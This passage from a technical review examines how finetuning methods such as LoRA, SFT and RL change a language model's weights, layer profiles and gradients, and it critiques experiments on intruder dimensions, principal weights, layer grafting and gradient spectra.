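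They also made artificial updates of equal norm. Updates concentrated in random directions produced intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength, while equally concentrated updates along the strongest base directions produced none. Spreading the update over 16 random directions delayed the first intruder by a factor of three. Whether an update produces intruders therefore depends on its direction and concentration as well as its size.

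Xie and Alanwar attribute the lack of intruders in full finetuning to the diff being spread over many directions. In their fully finetuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the diffs spread over roughly 385 and 345 directions by participation ratio, and the strongest part outside the main base directions had a median of 0.5% and 0.8% of the critical strength, respectively. Spreading is probably not the whole explanation, because these diffs were also too small to create intruders unless most of their strength was along the main base directions. Putting all the energy of a 385-direction diff into one direction would make that direction at most about 20 times stronger (√385), or only a tenth of the critical strength.

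Update size matters for LoRA too. In a rank-256 finetune of Mistral-7B, halving the learning rate reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 1.12 instead of 4.71, and accuracy on a mathematics test was 68.8% instead of 64.6%. When Xie and Alanwar lowered α instead, a uniform reduction preserved accuracy about as well as one tailored to each matrix's threshold. The formula is useful for choosing an overall strength, but these results don't show that it matters much which matrices receive the reduction.

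### Why RL might leave the main directions alone

Zhu and colleagues found much smaller rotations and spectral drifts after RL than after SFT. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives figures for Qwen3-8B and includes a third method, in which a teacher model guides a student model on text the student wrote.

| Method | Principal angles in one layer | Spectral drift, order of magnitude |
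|---|---|---|
| SFT | above 10° | 0.1% |
| On-policy distillation | about 1° | 0.01% |
| RL | below 0.5° | 0.001% |

Zhu and colleagues explain the RL result in three parts. First, RL trains on the model's own answers, and each training step changes the output probabilities only slightly. If the KL divergence between the model before and after a step is at most K, the step's length is at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the lowest curvature (sensitivity of the outputs) among the directions in which the step moves the weights. Second, they argue that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers these small steps away from the principal directions, where changes would affect the outputs most. Third, bf16 rounding hides many of the remaining changes, as described earlier.

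The mathematics shows only that a small step causes limited spectral drift and, if the gaps are large enough, limited rotation. This is true of any small step, including one from SFT at a low learning rate, and it doesn't determine the step's direction. The bound is also loose if μ is small, and it covers a single step, whereas a run can have thousands. The steering is a hypothesis that Zhu and colleagues test by experiment.

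The gap condition may also fail in practice. A version of it failed in all 9,840 of Xie and Alanwar's scans because neighbouring singular values were too close together. Their LoRA diffs were probably much stronger than typical RL diffs, so this does not show that the bound is uninformative for RL.

### Principal weights

Curvature takes too much compute to measure directly in a large model, so Zhu and colleagues use what they call principal weights as a substitute. To find them, they rebuild each base matrix from its k strongest singular directions and pick the largest entries of the result. The weights that RL visibly changed included fewer principal weights than a random selection would.

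The bf16 bias towards small weights described earlier could produce much of this pattern, because principal weights are often large. Zhu and colleagues found that most of the principal weights RL changed had small actual values, which fits this explanation. Repeating the count on float32 weights would help separate the effect of steering from the effect of rounding.

These overlaps are hard to compare with those for SFT because SFT changes nearly every weight. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, small weights made up 73% of the weights that RL changed and 32% of those that SFT changed. SFT changed 93% of all weights, so if small weights are 30% of the total, they could not have made up more than 32.4% of the SFT changes even if every one of them had changed. For the same reason, an overlap figure for such a dense update is weak evidence for Zhu and colleagues' claim that SFT targets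 principal weights.

They also tested the idea by training only selected weights of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RL. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | 320 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
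| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The order fits the theory, and the non-principal half did as well as a random selection of 74%. But the combined mask scored only 0.9 and 1.5 points higher than the random one, and the scores have no error bars. Rounding may also have slowed the principal-only run.

PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the base matrix's strongest singular directions, provides another test. Zhu and colleagues found that under RL it had no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at higher learning rates. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports the same collapse, but it also finds that MiLoRA fails, although MiLoRA starts from the weakest directions and should suit RL if the theory is right. The paper attributes this failure to MiLoRA's starting values being almost zero, after which the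 gradients pull the update back towards the strongest directions. If so, RL gradients do not inherently avoid those directions, at least in this LoRA setting.

### Rotating weights without changing the function

In their most direct test, Zhu and colleagues changed the base model before training. They rotated the value and output matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base so that the rotations cancelled out and the outputs stayed the same, as with the symmetries described earlier. In one of these layers they also reordered the attention heads, together with all the matching weights. They then ran RL and compared the positions of the weights that changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others.

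Because the altered model computed the same function, this result shows that the arrangement of the pretrained weights affects which positions RL changes. It is also good evidence that the overlap between runs described earlier comes from their shared base model.

Low overlap between the entries that RL changes in the original model and in a copy with rotated weights or reordered heads does not show that RL avoids principal directions. A rotation leaves every singular value of these matrices unchanged and turns the singular vectors along with the coordinates, so the principal directions still exist, and a plain gradient step would turn with them. Even if RL made exactly the same change to the model's function, that change would be spread over different entries. After the heads are reordered, the same position belongs to a different head, so low overlap is almost guaranteed.

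A stronger test would be to rotate the trained weights back before comparing them, or to measure the principal angles in the rotated model. Even then, the rotated run might differ from the ordinary one, because Adam and bf16 rounding both work entry by entry. Any remaining difference would measure how much the choice of coordinates affects training.

### Preserved directions in a changed model

A model can change substantially even when the principal angles and spectral drift are small. For the matrix with −3 in place of 3, both measures are zero, but the layer's strongest response has reversed. Finetuning is unlikely to reverse a direction like this, but the measures also ignore every direction outside the top k, and the earlier super-weight example shows that a tiny change can have a large effect.

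Singular-value finetuning, a more realistic case, trains only the singular values and keeps every singular vector fixed. Turkoglu and colleagues applied it to models for satellite images. On three image-labelling benchmarks, it reached an average score of 42.3%, compared with 44.5% for full finetuning. The gap was wider on a crop-classification task, where one model scored 73.7% with singular-value finetuning and 85.6% with full finetuning. So a model can learn a good deal, but not everything, without changing any direction. Turkoglu and colleagues also warn that high overlap between the old and new directions can mean that the model has not adapted enough.

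Zhu and colleagues compared SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B-Base that had similar mathematics scores and found much larger rotations after SFT. The amount of rotation therefore does not indicate how much a model improved at the task.

Small rotations may still accompany better-preserved representations. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) measures principal angles and spectral drift in activations instead of weights, and finds smaller shifts after RL than after SFT. These smaller shifts are more direct evidence that RL keeps the base model's features, at least on the inputs tested.

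### Differences in learning rate, size and number of steps

The comparisons between SFT and RL rarely control for the size of the update. Since spectral drift cannot exceed relative drift, an RL diff with a relative drift of 0.1% cannot have a spectral drift above 0.1%, whatever its direction. For small updates, the angles are also roughly proportional to the size of the update. In the Qwen3-8B comparison the angles differed by a factor of 20 or more, but the gaps in size between SFT and RL diffs reported earlier for other models can be at least as large, so size alone could account for the smaller angles.

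The usual gap in learning rates applies here too, since Zhu and colleagues trained their own RL models at a learning rate of only 0.000001. They also found small rotations after DPO. Their argument about training on the model's own answers does not directly cover DPO, which uses fixed answer pairs, but DPO diffs are also small. More training steps do not necessarily produce a larger change. *ISO* (2026) reports a spectral change of only about 0.01% after more than 3,000 RL updates to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

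A useful control would shrink the SFT diff to the norm of the RL diff, add it to the same base model and measure the angles again. It should also repeat the measurement with a random diff of the same norm. Turkoglu and colleagues found that random updates disturbed the main directions much less than finetuning updates of equal size, so a small rotation alone is not a sign of steering.

In many public model families, RL starts from the SFT model, so the SFT and RL diffs are measured from different starting weights. The near-zero cosines between SFT and RL diffs mentioned earlier come from models trained in this order. When both runs started independently from the same base, Qi and colleagues found the diffs substantially more aligned. Some of the apparent difference between the methods may therefore come from their order in the pipeline.

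## Which layers change most, and whether those layers matter

A layer profile shows how a measure of change varies from a model's first layer to its last. Developers act on such profiles when they freeze the lower layers or add LoRA matrices only to the upper ones. They assume that the layers that change most matter most for the new task.

Researchers make a profile from weights by computing the relative drift of each layer, usually pooling all the matrices in the layer. Absolute drift can give a profile with a different shape. If an early layer has a norm of 50, a late layer has a norm of 100, and both move by 1%, the relative profile is flat but the absolute profile is twice as high at the late layer.

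### Weight profiles and representation profiles

Many published profiles show representation change instead of weight change. To measure it, researchers run the same texts through the base and finetuned models and compare their activations at each depth, where each model's activations form a matrix with one row per text. Two common ways to compare these matrices, CKA and Procrustes distance, both start by subtracting the mean of each column.

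Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models arrange the texts relative to one another. If X holds the base activations and Y the finetuned ones, the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ contain the dot products between all pairs of texts. CKA is the cosine between these two matrices. It is 1 if the models arrange the texts in the same way, so researchers use 1 − CKA to measure the change.

Procrustes distance measures how much X and Y differ after both are rescaled to a Frobenius norm of 1 and Y is rotated or reflected to match X as closely as possible. It is the smallest value of ‖X − YR‖_F over all rotations and reflections R, and it ranges from 0 to √2 (about 1.41).

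Neither measure counts a rotation of all the activations as a change, so the rotation symmetry described earlier does not affect them.

Unlike a weight profile, a representation profile includes the effects of changes to earlier layers. If training changes only layer 3 of a 12-layer model, the weight profile has a single spike at layer 3, but the activations can differ at layer 3 and every later layer.

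*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) shows how different the profiles of weight drift and representation change can be. Billa finetuned BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in masked words, with the lower half of its layers frozen. Those layers had zero weight drift, but their activations still changed, with a Procrustes distance of 0.058 at 10% of the model's depth and 0.090 at 40%. A frozen layer gives the same output for the same input, so this change must have come from the embeddings below. At the output, the distance was 0.323, compared with 0.330 in a run that trained every layer. It would be hard to tell from the representation profile alone that half the layers had been frozen.

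### Representation change usually rises towards the output

Billa's preprint covers 240 finetuning runs on 15 models. Most of the models have fewer than 400 million weights, and the largest has 6.9 billion. They include BERT-style models, models that predict the next token, and two designs that do not use attention. Some runs kept the model's pretraining objective. Others used contrastive objectives such as SimCSE, which trains a model to give similar vectors to two noisy versions of one sentence and different vectors to different sentences.

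For each run, Billa measured representation change at seven depths on 290 fixed inputs and fitted a straight line to change against depth. A positive slope means that change tends to rise towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs in the main comparison, which used ordinary training settings, and −0.03 in the other. The pattern also held in 12 runs on larger models.

The slope can be positive even when the last layer did not change most. Billa trained Pythia-160M, a small next-token model, with SimCSE, and the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at the first depth, between 0.98 and 1.18 at the next five, and 0.57 at the output. The fitted slope was 0.418, one of the steeper values for that model. Billa describes all 189 profiles as rising steadily or almost steadily, which is too strong given cases like this.

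How concentrated the change appears also depends on the measure. Billa reports that, measured by 1 − CKA, the output accounts for 98% of the total change across the seven depths in GPT-2 medium and 41% in BERT-base. But 1 − CKA shrinks much faster than Procrustes distance as changes get smaller. In one BERT-base run, the change at the output was 5 times the change at the first depth by Procrustes distance and about 30 times by 1 − CKA. For GPT-2 trained on next-token prediction, the output accounts for about 62% of the summed Procrustes distances, which is still a strong concentration but leaves a much larger share in the earlier layers than 1 − CKA does.

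The training objective affects the slope too. In eight of nine models, objectives less like the pretraining objective tended to give steeper profiles, though each correlation was computed from only four or five objectives.

### Giving every layer the same size of update

Later layers might change more only because they are closer to the loss and receive larger updates. Billa tested this with an equal-step control. After each optimizer step, the training program rescaled each layer's update to 0.1% of the norm of that layer's weights, without changing the update's direction. For a layer with a weight norm of 100, the program would multiply an update of norm 0.02 by 5 and halve an update of norm 0.2.

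The table gives some of the slopes. In sequential models, the feed-forward block receives the residual stream after the attention block has added its output, whereas in parallel models both blocks receive the same input.

| Model | Block type | Objective | Ordinary slope | Equal-step slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | Next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | SimCSE | 0.332 | −0.233 |
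| Pythia-160M | Parallel | Next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | Next token | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | Next token | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Among the small models, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks, and both exceptions used SimCSE. With parallel blocks, it stayed clearly positive in only two of eight cases, both with objectives close to next-token prediction. This difference between block types did not persist at larger sizes. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion weights, both models kept a positive slope for next-token prediction, and the parallel model's slope was steeper. One model of each type at that size is too little evidence for a trend.

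Some of the collapsed slopes come from models that changed drastically at every depth. In GPT-2's SimCSE run, the control raised the Procrustes distance at the first depth from 0.10 to 1.07. All seven distances were then between 0.97 and 1.13, near the maximum of 1.41, so the slope was close to zero. Billa's explanation is that SimCSE gives the early layers of next-token models almost no gradient, so the control enlarged updates that were mostly noise.

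The control also increases the total amount of change, although Billa chose the 0.1% step to give about as much representation change as ordinary training. In BERT-base trained on masked words, the distance at the first depth was 0.066 after three passes through the data in the ordinary run, and 0.292 after only one pass in the equal-step run.

Billa interprets a slope that survives the control as a sign of depth structure in the model itself, but there are at least two other possible explanations. First, later layers could still drift further under the control, because drift depends on the directions of the steps as well as their size. Over 15,000 steps of 0.1%, a layer drifts by about 12% if the steps point in unrelated directions, and by much more if they tend to point the same way. Second, even if every layer drifted equally, representation change could rise with depth, because each layer's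 input already reflects the changes in the layers below it. The control does show that larger steps in later layers are not the only cause of the rising profile. Comparing its results with the net weight drift of each layer would help separate the remaining causes.

All of these runs used Wikipedia text, and none used instruction data, preference training or reinforcement learning. The findings may not carry over to the finetuning that produces chat and reasoning models.

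### The layers that moved most and the layers that tracked improvement

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) correlated the size of the weight change at each depth with the finetuned models' overall gain in accuracy on a set of benchmarks. They trained 1,070 models by SFT from 12 base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, using ten English datasets. Some runs used LoRA and others trained all the weights.

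Weight changes were larger towards the upper layers, but the correlation between a layer's drift and the accuracy gain peaked about 60% of the way through the model. Both can be true because the correlation depends on how a layer's drift varies between runs, not on how large the drift is. For example, three runs might improve accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. If the top layer drifts by 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.0%, its correlation with the gains is zero. If a middle layer drifts by 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.5%, its correlation is 1, even though it drifted less in every run.

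This doesn't show that the changes in the middle layers caused the gains. The runs used different datasets, and a property of the data could affect both the gain and where the weights move. For example, Harada and colleagues found that datasets the base model already predicted well, as measured by low perplexity, tended to produce larger gains. Comparing runs on data of similar perplexity would be a useful check.

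In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found a similar profile in released models. They compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the 32-billion-weight model, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Weight changes were also largest in the top layers.

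Their weight measure is the absolute Frobenius norm of the change in the four attention matrices. It leaves out the feed-forward matrices, which usually hold most of a layer's weights, and it can rise with depth just because later layers have larger weights. They also list the main base release as the starting point for the 1-billion-weight model, but Altaf found that the main version of that release does not match the SFT checkpoint. If they used that version, their weight profile for the 1B model compares two unrelated sets of weights. This would not affect the larger models.

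### Training only some of the layers

Zhao, Gong and colleagues then tested whether the layers that change most are the best ones to train. They applied LoRA only to a block of middle layers and reached 37.5% on GSM8K, a test of school-level math problems, compared with 28% for LoRA in every layer. Training only the bottom fifth or the top fifth of the layers did worse. They report the same tendency in Mistral-7B and in the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights.

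This is more direct evidence against choosing layers by how much they change, since the top layers had changed most in the released models. It doesn't show that the top layers' changes were useless in those models, because a new LoRA run may solve the task in a different way. LoRA in every layer also did worse than LoRA in the middle layers, even though it can make any change that middle-layer LoRA can. The cause was probably the optimizer settings or overfitting rather than a lack of capacity.

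Billa's smaller test gave mixed results. It compared LoRA in the layers whose representations changed most with LoRA in randomly chosen layers, using the same number of trainable weights. In Mamba-130M, a model without attention, the high-change layers did better in five of six comparisons. In BERT-base, training the high-change layers gave a lower loss for SimCSE but a higher loss for predicting masked words (2.440 against 2.305). Spreading the same number of trainable weights across all the layers usually worked best.

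Billa also trained only the top layers, adding more until the loss was within 5% of full finetuning. Mamba needed only the top two of its 24 layers for next-token prediction. BERT-base needed the top six of its 12 to predict masked words, and both models needed every layer for SimCSE. The number of layers needed therefore varies widely with the model and the objective, and Billa found it was only weakly related to how far the objective was from pretraining.

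### Copying layers from one model into another

Grafting tests the trained weights themselves. A researcher copies a span of layers from one finetuned model (the donor) into another model with the same architecture (the host) and, without further training, measures how the host's behaviour changes.

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, used grafting to compare several ways of choosing layers. They borrow the term "gradient" from neuroscience, where it means an axis that orders brain regions by the similarity of their connections, not the derivative of a loss. Billa uses "locality gradient" in a third sense, for the slope of a depth profile.

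To build their axis, Lee and colleagues recorded activations at 11 points in every layer while a model read 87 mathematics problems. They calculated the CKA between all pairs of points within the model, then used diffusion-map embedding to place the points on an axis, with points that had similar patterns of CKA values close together. They did this for a base model and a reasoning-trained version of it, aligned the two axes, and measured how far each layer's average position had moved. This displacement measures how much a layer's relationship to the rest of the model changed.

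One study covered six sets of models from the Ministral, Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion weights per model. Each set contained a base model, an instruct model and a reasoning-trained model. Displacement had clear local peaks, while relative drift was spread across the layers. The study compared the two profiles in each set, once for the change from base to instruct model and once for the change from base to reasoning model. The median rank correlation over these 12 comparisons was −0.014, so the layers whose weights moved furthest were generally not the layers with the largest displacement.

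For each set, Lee and colleagues chose one continuous span of high-displacement layers, 15% to 35% of the total, and copied all its weights from the reasoning model into the instruct model. They also tried spans of the same width at the peak of relative drift, at the peak of a simpler CKA-based measure, and in the middle of the model. MATH-87 is the set of 87 problems they used to find the spans, and AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition. The table averages their accuracy figures over the six hosts.

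| Layers copied into the instruct model | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 23.6% | 16.0% |
| Span of high displacement | 76.8% | 27.7% | 21.1% |
| Peak of CKA-based change | 73.1% | 21.3% | 16.5% |
| Middle of the model | 70.6% | 20.9% | 17.2% |
| Peak of relative drift | 70.4% | 18.9% | 14.9% |

Copying the high-displacement layers into a host gave higher mean accuracy than copying the layers at the drift peak in all 18 comparisons (six hosts, three tests each). The gap averaged 7.1 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 to 22.2. On average, copying the layers at the drift peak was worse than copying nothing.

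In four of the six sets, the span of layers where drift peaked was within the first nine layers. Harada and colleagues found the largest weight changes near the output, as did Zhao, Gong and colleagues, so there is no general rule about where the peak falls. Zhao, Gong and colleagues measured absolute changes in attention matrices alone, and most of the reasoning models were trained differently from the SFT models in the other two studies. Either difference could change where the peak falls.

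### How much a graft can show

The 18 comparisons are not fully independent, because they use the same six pairs of grafts on three related tests. The drift profiles also had no strong peaks, so their highest points may be close to arbitrary. The result is good evidence against choosing layers by relative drift in these models, but weaker evidence that displacement is the right alternative.

The selected span depends on the threshold, the reference model and the choice of text. Lee and colleagues normally included layers with at least 70% of the peak displacement, but they raised this to 85% for the Llama model because the lower threshold would have selected 15 of its 32 layers. When they measured displacement from the instruct model instead of the base model, the selected spans in the three Ministral sets did not overlap the original ones. Spans chosen using AIME 2025 problems beat the average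 of three random spans in only one of six models when tested on those problems.

On 413 problems from the same collection that were not among the 87 used for selection, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 3.6 points in five hosts and fell by 1.0 point in the sixth. Reasoning-trained models write longer answers, so Lee and colleagues also forced five of the hosts to write more without a graft. The longer answers matched or beat the graft in some cases but not consistently, so answer length probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

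A graft can fail because the copied layers contain nothing useful for the task or because they fit badly with the layers around them. Lee and colleagues showed how much the fit can matter in OLMo 3 7B by copying seven layers at a time from a model trained with SFT to reason into its base model. The base model alone solved 34.7 of the 87 problems on average. Copying layers 22 to 28 raised this to 44.7, while copying layers 24 to 30 lowered it to 12.3. The two grafts share five layers, so the poor result for layers 24 to 30 can't mean that all of those layers were unimportant in the donor. Copying layers 8 to 14, where Lee and colleagues had tracked displacement, raised the average to 41.7, less than copying layers 22 to 28 did.

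Fit probably explains part of the main result as well. Across the six instruct models, hosts with high-displacement grafts still solved 91.9% of the problems they could solve before, compared with 82.2% for grafts that did not overlap the chosen span. They also solved 18.1% of the problems they had previously failed, compared with 10.0%.

Copying layers from a finetuned model into another model can show that those layers are enough to improve that particular model, but not that the finetuned model needs them. Lee and colleagues tested both by swapping layers 13 to 18 between a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B and the instruct model it came from. Putting the medical model's layers into the instruct model raised accuracy on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. Putting the instruct model's layers into the medical model should have lowered accuracy if the medical skill depended on the replaced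 layers, but accuracy went from 73.0% to 73.8%, a change within the margin of error. The other layers were apparently enough to preserve the skill.

Parts of a model can also change a lot without transferring specialised skills when copied by themselves, as the output parts did in the experiments by Khan and colleagues.

### What a peak in a layer profile supports

A peak in a weight profile is evidence that one layer's weights moved further than the others' between two checkpoints, under a stated distance, but not that the training data caused the difference. For example, Billa's standard runs followed the common practice of lowering the learning rate with each layer further from the output, in this case by 5%. The lowest layer of a 12-layer model then trains at about 57% of the top layer's rate, which makes the weight profile more likely to rise towards the output, whatever the model learns.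 A second run with another seed would show whether a peak is stable, and a run on shuffled text would show whether it depends on meaningful data.

A peak in a representation profile supports the claim that activations at that depth changed most on the texts used for the measurement. The weight changes responsible may be in any earlier layer. To find them, a researcher could restore the base model's weights one layer at a time and measure the activations again.

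Showing that a layer matters requires testing the model's behaviour. Restoring the layer's base weights in the finetuned model tests whether the finetuned behaviour depends on that layer's changes, and copying the finetuned layer into the base model tests whether those changes are enough to produce it. Layers with little drift need the same tests, because testing only the layers that drifted most can't show that they matter more than the rest.

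## Measuring gradients layer by layer

Researchers can also make a layer profile from gradients. It shows the size of the gradient that a chosen set of examples produces in each layer at one checkpoint, so it doesn't require a second checkpoint or a training run. The profile depends on the examples as much as on the model, and much of a gradient's size can have little to do with what the model would learn from the examples.

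### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a checkpoint, a set of examples and a loss. The forward pass runs the model on an example, computes the loss and stores the input to each weight matrix. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every weight. The researcher saves the gradients and resets them to zero before the next example, without updating the weights as training would, so every gradient comes from the same model.

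Each weight matrix has a gradient matrix of the same shape. The attention blocks of OLMo-1B alone have 64 gradient matrices, each with 4.2 million entries, so researchers reduce each matrix to a few numbers.

If a_t is the input that a matrix W receives at position t in the text, and δ_t is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output Wa_t, the gradient of W for one example is

G = Σ_t δ_t a_tᵀ

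Each term in this sum has rank 1, so an example with 20 positions can't produce a gradient with a rank above 20.

The nuclear norm of G is the sum of its singular values. It measures size, but at a fixed Frobenius norm it also rises as the gradient spreads over more directions. A gradient with one nonzero singular value of 10 and a gradient with ten of 1 both have a nuclear norm of 10, but their Frobenius norms are 10 and about 3.2. Effective rank is defined as it is for weight diffs and doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size.

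For example, suppose an answer has a single token, and its gradient has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0). The nuclear norm is 3 and the effective rank is 1. Suppose the answer also has a second, more predictable token, whose gradient has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). If the loss is the average over the two tokens, the answer's gradient has rows (1.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). The nuclear norm falls to 2 and the effective rank rises to 1.75, although the first token is exactly as hard to predict as before.

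Two other measures are cosine similarities between gradient matrices. Same-layer similarity compares the gradients of two matrices in one layer, such as the key and value matrices, and adjacent-layer similarity compares the gradients of the same kind of matrix in neighbouring layers.

The term "gradient spectrum" can also refer to a measure of how much gradients differ between text sequences. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) computes one gradient per sequence, flattens each into a row of a matrix and takes that matrix's singular values. If every sequence had the same gradient, the matrix would have rank 1, even if the gradient had full rank before flattening.

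### Bare answers and step-by-step solutions

Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, used this procedure to compare training on bare answers with training on worked solutions. They tested the base and instruct versions of Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 examples per task. For most mathematics and commonsense datasets, they had three versions of each response: the answer alone, a short solution supplied with the dataset, and a detailed solution written by GPT-4o.

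The table gives the average absolute difference in nuclear norm between neighbouring layers for each attention matrix. The model is Qwen2-1.5B, and the data is AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

| Matrix | Answer alone | Short solution | Detailed solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4.42 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Key | 7.06 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Value | 17.32 | 2.36 | 0.64 |
| Output | 12.91 | 1.97 | 0.64 |

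The differences in gradient norm between layers were 16 to 27 times smaller for detailed solutions than for bare answers, and the pattern was similar on ECQA, a commonsense dataset. Li and colleagues concluded that detailed reasoning gives smaller gradients that are more even across layers, and suggested that this makes training more stable. The measurements are stronger evidence for smaller gradients than for more even ones, because shrinking every layer's gradient tenfold would also shrink the differences between layers tenfold without changing their relative sizes. Dividing each difference by the average norm would separate the two effects. Li and colleagues did not train the models, so they could not observe stability directly.

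They then compared correct answers with irrelevant ones. For bare answers, they shuffled the answers between questions so that every question had a wrong one. The nuclear norms changed by less than 1%. For detailed solutions, they split the text into sentences and shuffled the sentences across the dataset. This raised the norms of the value and output gradients by 81% and 72% on AQuA, and all four norms by 41% to 50% on ECQA. The largest relative increases were in the first eight layers.

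Li and colleagues take the result for bare answers as a sign that the models cannot connect question and answer without explicit reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the models were close to guessing. In the toy model with two tokens, the gradient at w = 0 is −0.5 if the first token is right and +0.5 if the second is right. These gradients differ only in sign, so they have the same nuclear norm.

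The incorrect detailed solutions were assembled from sentences about different problems, which makes them incoherent, so their larger gradients could reflect the incoherence rather than the wrong reasoning. A fairer test would use fluent solutions that contain one false step.

On encyclopedia text, correct and irrelevant passages gave nearly identical profiles. Passages about rarely viewed topics gave much larger gradients than passages about popular ones. Instruct models did not separate correct from irrelevant answers noticeably better than base models. However, they had larger gradients on encyclopedia text and differed clearly from base models on short solutions.

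### Data quality and reasoning data

*How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same team, added effective rank and the two similarity measures. It covered nine models with 1 to 14 billion weights from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families.

For instruction data, the researchers scored examples from three public datasets in four ways. IFD compares how well a model predicts the answer with and without the instruction, InsTag counts the topics and intentions in an instruction, a reward model rates the answer, and GPT-4o rates the instruction's difficulty. They took the 200 highest- and 200 lowest-scoring examples under each measure. For reasoning data, they compared s1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems, with the easier school problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the answers for both sets.

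The table gives results for the query matrices of Qwen2.5-7B. "High" means the high-scoring group, or s1.1 in the last row.

| Data and score | Nuclear norm, high | Nuclear norm, low | Effective rank, high | Effective rank, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM, IFD | 1.4 | 4.6 | 131.9 | 12.7 |
| WizardLM, InsTag | 1.9 | 3.2 | 141.2 | 21.5 |
| WizardLM, difficulty | 1.9 | 2.7 | 133.2 | 20.0 |
| WizardLM, reward | 1.2 | 3.6 | 131.4 | 38.6 |
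| Magpie, difficulty | 1.8 | 1.8 | 153.3 | 124.4 |
| Reasoning, s1.1 and GSM8K | 1.3 | 1.5 | 361.2 | 203.3 |

Li and colleagues concluded that better data has gradients with a lower nuclear norm and a higher effective rank, and that this pattern unifies the four scores. They found effective rank more sensitive because it still separated the groups in Magpie, a dataset that its creators had already filtered. The nuclear norm was less consistent there. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Magpie's high-IFD group had a larger nuclear norm for the query matrices than the low-IFD group, at 1.6 against 1.2.

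In these comparisons, reasoning data had lower norms and higher effective ranks than instruction data, which the researchers interpret as a sign of higher quality and "richer" updates. Answer length is a strong alternative explanation. They chose the groups by score alone, and low-scoring or easy instructions probably have shorter answers on average. A short answer limits the rank of its gradient, as in the two-token example, so an effective rank of 12.7 could mean that many answers in that group are short. Reasoning models also write much longer answers than other models. Cutting all answers to the same number of tokens would test this explanation.

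The gap in effective rank between s1.1 and GSM8K was wider in larger models, and Li and colleagues suggest that larger models are more sensitive to data quality. But larger models also have larger matrices, which have a higher maximum rank, so comparisons between models should express the gap as a fraction of that maximum.

The similarity measures were close to zero for all the data, mostly between −0.002 and 0.002. Li and colleagues conclude that these measures are poor indicators of data quality. Values near zero are expected for any data, because a given row of a key matrix has no special relation to the same row of a value matrix or of the next layer's key matrix. The cosine similarity between gradients of the same matrix on two datasets would be more informative.

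### A result in the opposite direction

In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same two measures and found nearly the reverse. They generated short solutions to 500 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and long ones with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. They then measured the gradients these solutions produced in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Long solutions gave larger nuclear norms at every size. In the 7B model, the norm for the value matrices rose from 2.08 to 3.36, while the effective rank fell from 11.09 to 6.36. Effective rank also fell clearly in the 3B model, but the results were mixed in the 1.5B model.

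The short solutions came from a model closely related to the ones tested, so they were probably easier for those models to predict. In the 2024 experiments by Li and colleagues, the longest answers were GPT-4o's orderly explanations. In both studies, the longer answers had different writers from the shorter ones, so neither design separates the effect of length from the effect of the writer. The procedures probably differ in some other way too, because the 7B model's effective ranks are around 10 in one study and above 100 for most data in the other.

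Lan and colleagues interpret a larger nuclear norm as a stronger and richer training signal, while Li and colleagues interpret it as a sign of worse data. In training, short solutions produced better 1.5B and 3B models, but long ones were slightly better for the 7B model, where the long solutions' norms were most inflated. A large gradient is therefore not a reliable sign of either good or bad data.

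### What else changes the size of a gradient

The size of a gradient depends on how the loss treats answer length. Both studies by Li and colleagues average the loss over the tokens of each answer. Summing the loss would make the gradient of a 200-token answer 200 times larger, and could reverse the order of the AQuA results. If a training program averages over all the tokens in a batch, long answers have more influence than short ones, and a profile based on per-answer averages would misjudge how much each answer contributes.

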